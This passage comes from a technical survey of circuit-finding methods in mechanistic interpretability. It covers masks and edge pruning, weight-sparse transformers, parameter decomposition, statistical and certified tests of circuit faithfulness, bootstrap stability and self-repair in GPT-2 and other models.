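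The subnetworks beat a conventional probe with one hidden layer on all three tasks. For parts of speech and grammatical links, accuracy stayed high even when the mask had 72 on/off switches, one for each large weight matrix. The conventional probe's accuracy fell sharply when its description was limited to about 20,000 bits. A mask with 72 switches can encode little information about a task, although the output classifier can still learn some of the task.

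Researchers can also use a mask to search for an intermediate variable that a model might compute. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a mask over the neurons in one attention or MLP block so that the block's outputs clustered by the proposed variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They checked the result by classifying new outputs based on a comparison with only one example for each value of the variable.

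One of their small transformers computed the remainder when $a^2-b^2$ is divided by 113. It could have squared each number and subtracted, or multiplied $(a+b)$ by $(a-b)$. The masks found $a^2$ and $-b^2$ almost perfectly but failed to find $a+b$ or $a-b$, so the model apparently squared and subtracted.

Another transformer computed $a^2+b$, a task that doesn't require $b^2$. An ordinary linear probe still recovered $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, because any information that identifies $b$ also determines $b^2$. The mask reached 54.9% accuracy, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the mask is less likely than the probe to find variables the model doesn't use, at least in small models where the researchers know what the task requires.

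### Scaling masks to circuits

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the switches on edges between components. A closed edge carries its value from a counterfactual prompt, and a partly open edge blends the two. If component $j$ outputs $y_j$ on the original prompt and $\tilde y_j$ on the counterfactual, the edge to component $i$ carries

$$z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j$$

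where $z_{ji}$ is the switch. Each component now receives its own mixture, so the model can't keep one running residual stream for all of them. It has to store every earlier output separately, which takes more memory. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each component a switch that closes all its outgoing edges at once, because training with edge switches alone left too many edges open.

Edge Pruning trains the switches to match the full model's predictions. The tests on IOI used new prompts from 30 sentence templates and compared GPT-2 small circuits that left out about 96.6% of the edges. With 200 training prompts, Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes, ACDC reached 0.92 in about five hours, and EAP reached 3.47 in 21 seconds. Guessing at random between the two names would have scored about 0.69. Edge Pruning also exactly recovered the known circuits in two models compiled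 with Tracr, using zeros as the replacement values.

The method then scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with three worked examples:

| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
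|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Example circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The two circuits share most of the smaller one's edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. Accuracy overstates how closely the instruction circuit matches the full model. The circuit's accuracy was less than three points below the model's, but the two gave the same answer on only 90% of prompts. The search needed 32 high-end GPUs, and the researchers interpreted only a small region of the result.

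### Random networks and other controls

A mask with a million switches has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and choosing among them is itself a form of learning. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work that used masks to adapt an image model to new tasks without changing its weights. Even in a network with random weights, mask training can find subnetworks that perform well on image tasks. A subnetwork that performs a task may therefore compute a function that mask training created and the full network never computed.

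The most direct control is to repeat the search on a random network. Cao and colleagues did this twice, first resetting BERT's layers to random values and then also resetting its word vectors. The scores, in percent, are accuracies or the standard equivalent for the task:

| Task | Method | Trained model | Random layers | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93 | 88 | 72 |
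| Parts of speech | Conventional probe | 90 | 87 | 69 |
| Grammatical links | Mask | 87 | 54 | 40 |
| Grammatical links | Conventional probe | 77 | 54 | 43 |
| Names | Mask | 88 | 68 | 31 |
| Names | Conventional probe | 85 | 69 | 53 |

The score for parts of speech is 93%, but it is already 88% with random layers, because the word alone is usually enough to identify its part of speech. The 33-point gap for grammatical links is much stronger evidence that training put the information in the layers. Cao and colleagues say that masks are less able than conventional probes to learn tasks on their own, but their results clearly support this only for names in the fully random model.

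The subnetworks' locations are further evidence. In the trained model, the weights for parts of speech were concentrated in earlier layers than those for grammatical links, and the weights for names were in later layers still. In the model with random layers, the subnetworks were spread evenly. In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues also repeated their tests on random networks. Three of their patterns of results, including the weak one for the number of shapes, didn't differ significantly from those in the random networks, but the rest did.

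Removing the subnetwork from the original model tests whether the model uses those weights. In GPT-2 small, Lepori and colleagues found neurons in layer 6's attention block that seemed to represent whether a subject was singular or plural. Removing them made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no such effect, so the damage wasn't simply due to the number removed. They failed to find a circuit for the same task in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

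Removing weights isn't enough to establish what they compute. In the $a^2+b$ model, removing the neurons that the mask selected in the failed search for $b^2$ also destroyed the model's performance. Those neurons were important even though they didn't compute $b^2$.

### Networks trained to be easy to isolate

Most networks spread each computation over many weights, which makes small circuits hard to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers tried to prevent this by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

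They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two continuations. For each task, they trained a mask over individual neurons and individual channels of the attention heads and residual stream. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its mean value over the training text. The mask had to keep the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. At the same task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

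One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies a positive or negative number to the end of the string.
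4. A positive number raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative number raises that of the single one.

The head's query is roughly constant because the head always looks for the same thing. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine of them.

The researchers used a second circuit to predict a failure in the full model. To decide whether to close one list or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. In a long list, the average becomes small even when the list is nested, so the researchers predicted that the model would close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so it wasn't specific to sparse training.

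The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so OpenAI's researchers don't expect to build frontier models this way. They also trained "bridges" that translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

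### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

A 2026 replication with weight-sparse models trained on simple English stories mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but further tests showed that the masks could misrepresent the full models.

One test used a nonsense task in which the "right" next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet training a mask found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed a smaller circuit of about 10 nodes, but the nonsense task shows that small size and high accuracy don't prove a circuit existed before the mask was trained.

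Another circuit for choosing pronouns left out the full model's attention pattern, in which a head attends strongly to the person's name. The circuit contained none of the head's query or key channels, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the value channels it kept were active almost only on names. Other nodes changed meaning. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit, so a researcher who labelled it from the circuit alone would describe the full model incorrectly.

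The clearest failure came from prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right next word is "him". The mask's training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could choose the pronoun that matched the first person's gender or the one opposite to the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts, so it couldn't have been using the second rule. Of 100 masks trained from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

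Layer normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up whatever is left, so a weak signal can look sufficient. Fixing the scale at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. It also helped one model's circuits handle matching genders but made another's worse.

These results count against the mask-training procedure more than against weight-sparse models. The replication also replaced removed activations with zeros, whereas OpenAI's researchers used mean activations. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful.

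### Splitting the weights into components

A trained mask removes everything outside the circuit in one fixed way, so training can settle on removals whose errors happen to cancel. A stricter test removes the supposedly unneeded parts in many combinations, including the most damaging ones. Parameter decomposition includes this test in training.

It also doesn't assume that single weights or neurons are the right parts to isolate. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simpler matrices:

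$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each of these components reads one direction, $v_c$, from its input $x$ and writes along another, $u_c$, scaled by $v_c^\top x$. Many components can share the same weights, which an on/off mask over weights can't represent. A second network learns which components matter for each input. Training aims to use as few components as possible while keeping the model's output unchanged when the others are partly or completely removed.

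Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. The largest language model decomposed in full when Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) wrote *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* had four layers and 28 million parameters, not counting its word vectors. Their version decomposes only the parts that process chosen target inputs and puts everything else in a remainder:

$$W'=\sum_i m_i\,u_i v_i^\top+m_\Delta\Big(W-\sum_i u_i v_i^\top\Big)$$

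The values of $m$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of each part stays. On target inputs, training searches for the most damaging removals, including removal of the remainder, so the components must reproduce the model's output without it. On ordinary text, the remainder stays. Ordinary text is needed because the target inputs use only some directions in the model's activations. Without ordinary text, the components can do anything in the other directions, and removing them damages unrelated behaviour.

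Vigouroux and Sharkey tested the method on the four-layer model with two prompts from Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They found 77 components, 69 of which had a close match in at least one result when they decomposed each prompt separately. Two runs from different random starts also gave similar results, especially for the directions that components read. However, full decomposition finds 1,708 components active on the same two prompts. One reason for the gap is that a narrow target can merge components that always act together, so the choice of inputs affects which parts the method finds.

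They then used CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, as the target. With about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition, they found 1,638 components, compared with 9,972 for the whole model. A model made only of these components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language they tried. On English text, it mostly predicted "the".

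Redundant mechanisms remain a problem because training rewards explanations with few components. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small model in which either of two attention layers could copy a number by itself. The decomposition missed many of the components because the output could be reproduced without them. To look for missing duplicates elsewhere, they checked whether removing a component did more damage in the isolated circuit than in the full model. They found preliminary signs of missing duplicates in the CSS decomposition, but not in a decomposition of the numpy and pandas prompts in a 12-layer model.

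## Testing a circuit against chance, new samples and worst cases

A search or a trained mask will return a subgraph for almost any task, even a nonsense one, so the subgraph's faithfulness score alone doesn't show whether it is better than chance. Shi and colleagues designed five statistical tests for this and applied them to six published circuits. Two are in small models compiled with Tracr, where the true circuit is known. The others are the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, the Python documentation ("docstring") circuit in a four-layer model, and an induction circuit in a two-layer model.

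Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher rejects only if the data would have a probability below 5% under that hypothesis. In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the researcher retains it. In the two flexible tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit does not clearly beat random ones, so a circuit passes if the researcher rejects it.

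| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass | Circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of prompts | Retain | Compiled |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Retain | Compiled, induction |
| Minimality | Each edge matters more than at least 90% of randomly added edges | Retain for every edge | Compiled, induction, docstring (disputed) |
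| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time | Reject | All four from trained models, against random circuits of different sizes |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one at most 90% of the time | Reject | All four, or all but docstring, depending on the random circuits |

Shi and colleagues' definitions and detailed results show that a tick in their table for the strict tests means the null hypothesis was retained, not rejected as the caption states.

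### The three strict tests

For the equivalence test, let $\Delta$ be the circuit's task score on a prompt minus the full model's. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \left|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\right|<0.1$$

None of the circuits from trained models came close to passing. The IOI circuit outscored GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, and the figures for docstring, Greater-Than and induction were 10%, 7% and 3%. The compiled circuits match their models exactly, so they pass without a test. The test counts wins and ignores their size, so it fails a circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model but passes one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest.

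The independence test ablates the circuit and compares the scores of what remains with the full model's scores on the same prompts. If the circuit held everything relevant to the task, the two sets of scores would be unrelated. Shi and colleagues measured how related they were with a statistic that also detects nonlinear patterns. They then shuffled the model's scores among the prompts many times and counted how often a shuffled pairing looked more related than the real one. For induction this happened 67% of the time, so they could not reject independence. For IOI and docstring it happened 1% of the time, and for Greater-Than almost never. In those three cases, the rest of the model still carries some information about the task, though possibly not enough to perform it.

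To test minimality, a researcher needs to know how much the score changes when a useless edge disappears. Shi and colleagues estimated this by adding a random path from input to output to the circuit, then removing one of the new edges. They measured the effect of removing edge $e$ from circuit $C$ as

$$\delta(e,C)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x),y)-s(C_{-e}(x),y)\big|$$

where $s$ is the task score, $y$ is the right answer and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge. They repeated this with 10,000 random edges for each GPT-2 circuit and 1,000 for each of the others, then compared every real edge with the results. One edge that fails the comparison is enough to fail the circuit, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

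It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main results list it as minimal, but according to the appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits passed the minimality test, and fewer than half of the docstring edges could be distinguished from random ones.

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits clearly failed. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with the least important, and found that they could remove about 50% of the Greater-Than edges and 20% of the IOI edges with little loss of faithfulness. For IOI, faithfulness sometimes improved as they removed more edges, which is consistent with the circuit having heads that work against the right answer.

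The induction circuit did best of the four circuits from trained models, yet it almost never outscored the full model. A circuit can have no useless edges and leave no detectable information about the task outside it, but still do the task worse than the full model.

When a circuit passes a test by failing to reject the null hypothesis, having less data also makes it easier to pass. For example, a circuit that wins on 3 of 10 prompts passes the equivalence test because 10 prompts are too few to rule out a true win rate of 40–60%, while a circuit that wins on 300 of 1,000 fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

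### Random circuits as a baseline

For the flexible tests, Shi and colleagues built random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reached a chosen number of edges. They drew 100 of these circuits for each comparison. To pass the sufficiency test at the 5% level, a circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them.

The test gets harder as the random circuits get larger. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, while the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. This rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the circuits are complete. If a random circuit keeps each edge with 90% probability, its chance of keeping all the edges of a 100-edge mechanism is about 0.003%, so nearly every random circuit of that size is missing part of the mechanism.

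Shi and colleagues predict more precisely that if a candidate circuit is the whole mechanism, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they contain it. The prediction roughly held, more closely for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit.

The partial necessity test compares the damage from ablating the candidate circuit with the damage from ablating a random circuit of the same size. Ablating each of the four candidates did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the edges outside it. When the random circuits could include any edge in the model, the docstring candidate no longer passed.

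Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger, up to the whole model. For IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement values were counterfactual, but not when they were zeros.

This may be because the parts outside the circuit push the answer in the wrong direction. If every edge carries its counterfactual value, the model gives its output for the counterfactual prompt, where the logit difference between the two original names might be around 0. If only the circuit's edges carry those values, the rest of the model still responds to the original prompt and could push the difference to, say, −0.5. That is further than 0 from a normal value of 3.5, so it counts as more damage. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly when the ablation uses counterfactual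 values.

### How much a circuit changes with the sample

These tests evaluate a circuit that has already been found, but another batch of prompts might have produced a different one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as an estimation problem. Each edge has an average effect over all the prompts that express a task. A researcher estimates this average from a limited sample, then applies a cutoff to decide which edges to keep.

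In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With EAP's fast estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. However, many edges near the cutoff have similar averages, so small errors can still change which ones are included in the circuit.

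To measure the result, they compared the edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$ of two circuits using the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have an index of 0.56. Méloux and colleagues created 100 bootstrap samples for each task, meaning that they drew prompts at random from the original set and allowed repeats. They ran EAP-IG on each sample. The table gives the average overlap between the resulting circuits and, in brackets, how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's:

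| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Greater-Than | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models. The figures in brackets weaken this conclusion, because many of the Llama circuits disagreed with the model on most prompts, so a careful researcher would have rejected them anyway. The Greater-Than circuits are better evidence of instability, because they overlapped little even though they matched the model about 79% of the time.

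Circuits were more stable across newly generated datasets (average overlap 0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80) than across bootstrap samples. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with some repeated, which makes it a harsher test than a fresh sample of the same size.

Wu and colleagues found groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no edges, which seems to conflict with the result for paraphrases. But the 0.80 average leaves out subject-verb agreement, the task on which they found that split most clearly. Averaging over a dataset with several templates can also produce a stable mixture of circuits that the model never uses together, so Wu and colleagues searched for circuits separately for each template when they measured stability.

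They also checked whether OpenAI's weight-sparse models avoid the problem, since a model with fewer weights might have to reuse one mechanism for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, by a comparable amount on one task. The sparser models may therefore just use each part for more purposes.

Search settings can affect the resulting circuit as much as prompts do. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found a 10-edge circuit with one version of EAP-IG and a 28-edge circuit with another. The two circuits shared only three edges, although each disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts. They also ran 330 searches on the same task in GPT-2 small, with different settings and samples. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared in a circuit, which suggests that the searches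 find a relevant region of the model. However, just seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap and the spread in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also recommend reporting results for other settings and other strengths of the counterfactual. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two 100-edge circuits would need to share about 89 edges to reach it. In the table above, only GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement meet this standard.

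Wu and colleagues' results are a reason to report each template separately and to report more than one circuit size. On one prompt, a 31-edge circuit missed the full model's effect by 27%, but a larger circuit had an error about 80 times the size of that effect, probably because the effect was close to zero. To avoid picking a size that happens to look good, Wu and colleagues use the largest error found at the chosen size or any larger one.

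### Certifying a circuit against changes to the data

Bootstrap samples show how much a circuit varies in practice, but they can't rule out a different result on an untried dataset. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, provide a guarantee that covers every dataset within a limited number of changes from the original. Their method can use almost any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, then search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
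2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
3. Keep a component if the evidence shows that it appears in more than, say, 95% of runs. Treat a component that is absent equally often as certified to be outside the circuit.
4. Leave out all other components as undecided.

The guarantee works because a changed example can't affect a run that deletes it. Let $p$ be the deletion probability and $\tau$ the threshold in step 3. If someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples, a run avoids all of them with probability $p^r$. The changes can therefore affect at most a share $1-p^r$ of the votes. A component that began with more than $\tau$ of the votes keeps its majority if $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$. The largest number of changes that satisfies this is

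$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

With $\tau=0.95$, deleting 60% of the examples protects against one change, and deleting 99% protects against 59. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues state that a certified component's status will not change, but they prove something slightly weaker, that it keeps a majority of the votes. After a change to the data, a component's share of the votes could fall from 96% to 80%. Running the procedure again would then leave the component undecided and drop it from the circuit.

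An experiment on ResNet-101, an image classifier, used 50 images per class to find a circuit for each of 100 classes. The certified circuits kept 34% of the model's components and reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for the best uncertified circuits, which kept 70%. The full model's accuracy was 78%.

These accuracy figures don't show that the circuits match the model. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. On images chosen to fool classifiers, the full model was 7% accurate and the certified circuits were 94% accurate. A circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour would have failed on most of those images too.

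The results in GPT-2 small are easier to interpret. On IOI, the certified and uncertified circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified one contained 13% of the model's edges, compared with 30% for the uncertified one. On Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. The guarantees covered between 8 and 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. The largest guarantees required deleting each prompt with 99% probability, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in more than a third of runs, so they depend on how the search treats an empty set of prompts.

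Anani and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure on ResNet-101 with 40 random seeds. The average overlap between circuits was 0.97, and it stayed above 0.95 for the least stable classes. The seeds changed which images each run deleted, so the result doesn't show whether two separately trained networks would have the same circuit.

Repeating a search many times can take little time. For one ResNet-101 class, 1,000 full searches took about 17 minutes on one GPU. Computing each image's scores once and reusing them cut this to 2.4 seconds. A single ordinary search took 1.0 second. This shortcut suits methods that average a separate score for each example. ACDC would have to start again each time, because each of its tests depends on which edges it has already removed.

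Certifying a circuit against more changes requires more data. With 50 images per class, certified circuits got noticeably worse when the guarantee had to cover 11 or more changes. With 1,000 images, circuits certified against 59 changes still beat uncertified ones.

### Proving agreement over continuous ranges

Even a perfectly stable circuit can give a different output from the model on an untested input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this with network verification, which uses software to prove that a property holds for every input in a continuous region. For example, a verifier might prove that no small change to an image's pixels can change the label the network assigns.

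A verifier normally checks one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full model $f_G$ and a copy of the circuit $f_C$ into a single network and give both the same input. The verifier then tries to prove that

$$|f_C(z)-f_G(z)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x$$

where $x$ is a real image, $\varepsilon$ limits how far any pixel can change, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable difference in the output.

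A second version covers the values that replace the activations of ablated components. The circuit processes the original image, and the replacement values come from running the full model on any image in a continuous region. The verifier must prove that the circuit's output stays within $\delta$ of the model's normal output for all replacement values this can produce.

The search starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the condition still holds. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with an ordinary check on sample images and then used the verifier to test the circuits it found. The table shows how many of these ordinary circuits met each condition, with the average time for a certified search in brackets:

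| Network | Components | All nearby inputs | All replacement values, for circuits found with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% (3 min) | 57.1% (3 min) |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% (10 min) | 58.0% (12 min) |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% (17 min) | 38.0% (48 min) |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% (50 min) | 46.4% (90 min) |

The certified circuits always meet the condition, because the search checks it at every step. They were about the same size as the ordinary ones, which took less than a second to find. For everyday objects, the certified circuits averaged 19 filters for nearby inputs, compared with 16 for the ordinary circuits. For replacement values, both kinds kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so neither isolated much. Each circuit covered only three images and nearby inputs, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a whole class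 of images.

Hadad and colleagues also studied what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Suppose a circuit computes $x+y-y$ with one component for each term. Removing either $y$ component breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the correct answer, $x$. A search that removes one component at a time would stop too early. Shi and colleagues' minimality test misses this kind of redundancy too, because it removes one edge at a time.

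They prove that this can't happen if a valid circuit always stays valid when components are added. Certifying inputs and replacement values together guarantees this property if the range for replacement values includes the range for inputs and the model could produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. The second condition is hard to meet because activations in a real network depend on one another.

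When adding components never invalidates a circuit, a researcher can also calculate a lower limit on circuit size. If removing components A and B together breaks the full network, every valid circuit must contain at least one of them. Hadad and colleagues collected many sets like A and B and calculated the fewest components needed to include at least one from each set. For some handwritten digits, the one-at-a-time search had found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would meet the condition.

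Scale is the main obstacle. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, while GPT-2 small has about 124 million. Hadad and colleagues tested only small vision networks, and they say verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

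## What a high faithfulness score can hide

Even a certified circuit shows only that one subgraph can reproduce the model's output under a particular test. Other parts of the model may do the same job, and a very different subgraph may score just as well. The circuit may also fail when the task is worded differently, or score higher than a circuit that matches the model better.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2 small's name movers, backup heads compensated for most of their effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls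 when the layer is ablated, which also disrupts any later layers that depend on it.

The total effect should therefore be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. The other attention layers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout causes self-repair, but this model was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause.

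Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

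Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that a head's average self-repair is a poor guide to what happens on any one prompt. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this repair doesn't involve a backup component at all. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final layer normalisation then amplifies what is left, as it did in the weight-sparse models. If normalisation divides the stream by $S$ before ablation and by $S'$ after it, and no other component responds, then

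$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the normalisation ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30 and removing the head's rescaled effect subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Small sets of MLP neurons, which differ between prompts, account for some of the rest. They normally cancel part of what the head writes, and they cancel less when the head is removed.

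When a head has a large direct effect but a small total effect, self-repair is the likely cause. To measure how much of the repair comes from normalisation, a researcher can ablate the head, freeze every later component at its original output and let only the normalisation scale change.

If the claim is only about the model's normal operation, a circuit can reasonably leave out a backup that acts only after damage. But a search that ranks heads by the damage from ablating them can also miss heads that the model normally uses, because something else repairs the damage.

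### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to the definition of causation behind ablation, that A causes B if B would not have happened without A. In a standard counterexample from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this definition neither rock caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The OR example from the discussion of patching directions has the same structure.

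Backup heads are a case of preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle before Billy's can reach it. Preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did when they found the backup name movers. In overdetermination, several components are each sufficient for the effect at the same time, so ablating any one of them may change nothing and the search has to test sets of components. Testing every set is infeasible, and Mueller suggests greedy searches as a compromise.

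Mueller also recommends testing in both patching directions and using varied prompts. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help the model predict country names. They could look like duplicates on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts could reveal that they detect different terms.

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel contributions usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect. A later result in GPT-2 comes close to a demonstration. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, removed up to three edges from the otherwise intact model and measured how often it still ranked the right IOI name above the wrong one:

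| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Testing each edge separately would suggest that none of the three matters. The extra damage from cutting a second edge is puzzling, though, because the three edges form a single path, from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Cutting one edge already blocks that path, so the extra damage must involve other routes.

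### Different circuits for the same task

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this for multilayer perceptrons trained on simple logical functions in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Several algorithms passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match several parts of the same network.

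Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They trained masks over edges, using zeros as the replacement values, and penalised each new mask for reusing edges from an earlier circuit $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 when the mask is likely to keep edge $e$. The rest of the training objective rewards small, accurate circuits whose removal makes the model fail at the task.

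For IOI, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one, yet they shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for two random sets of those sizes. On grammar tasks and Python documentation, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5–11%.

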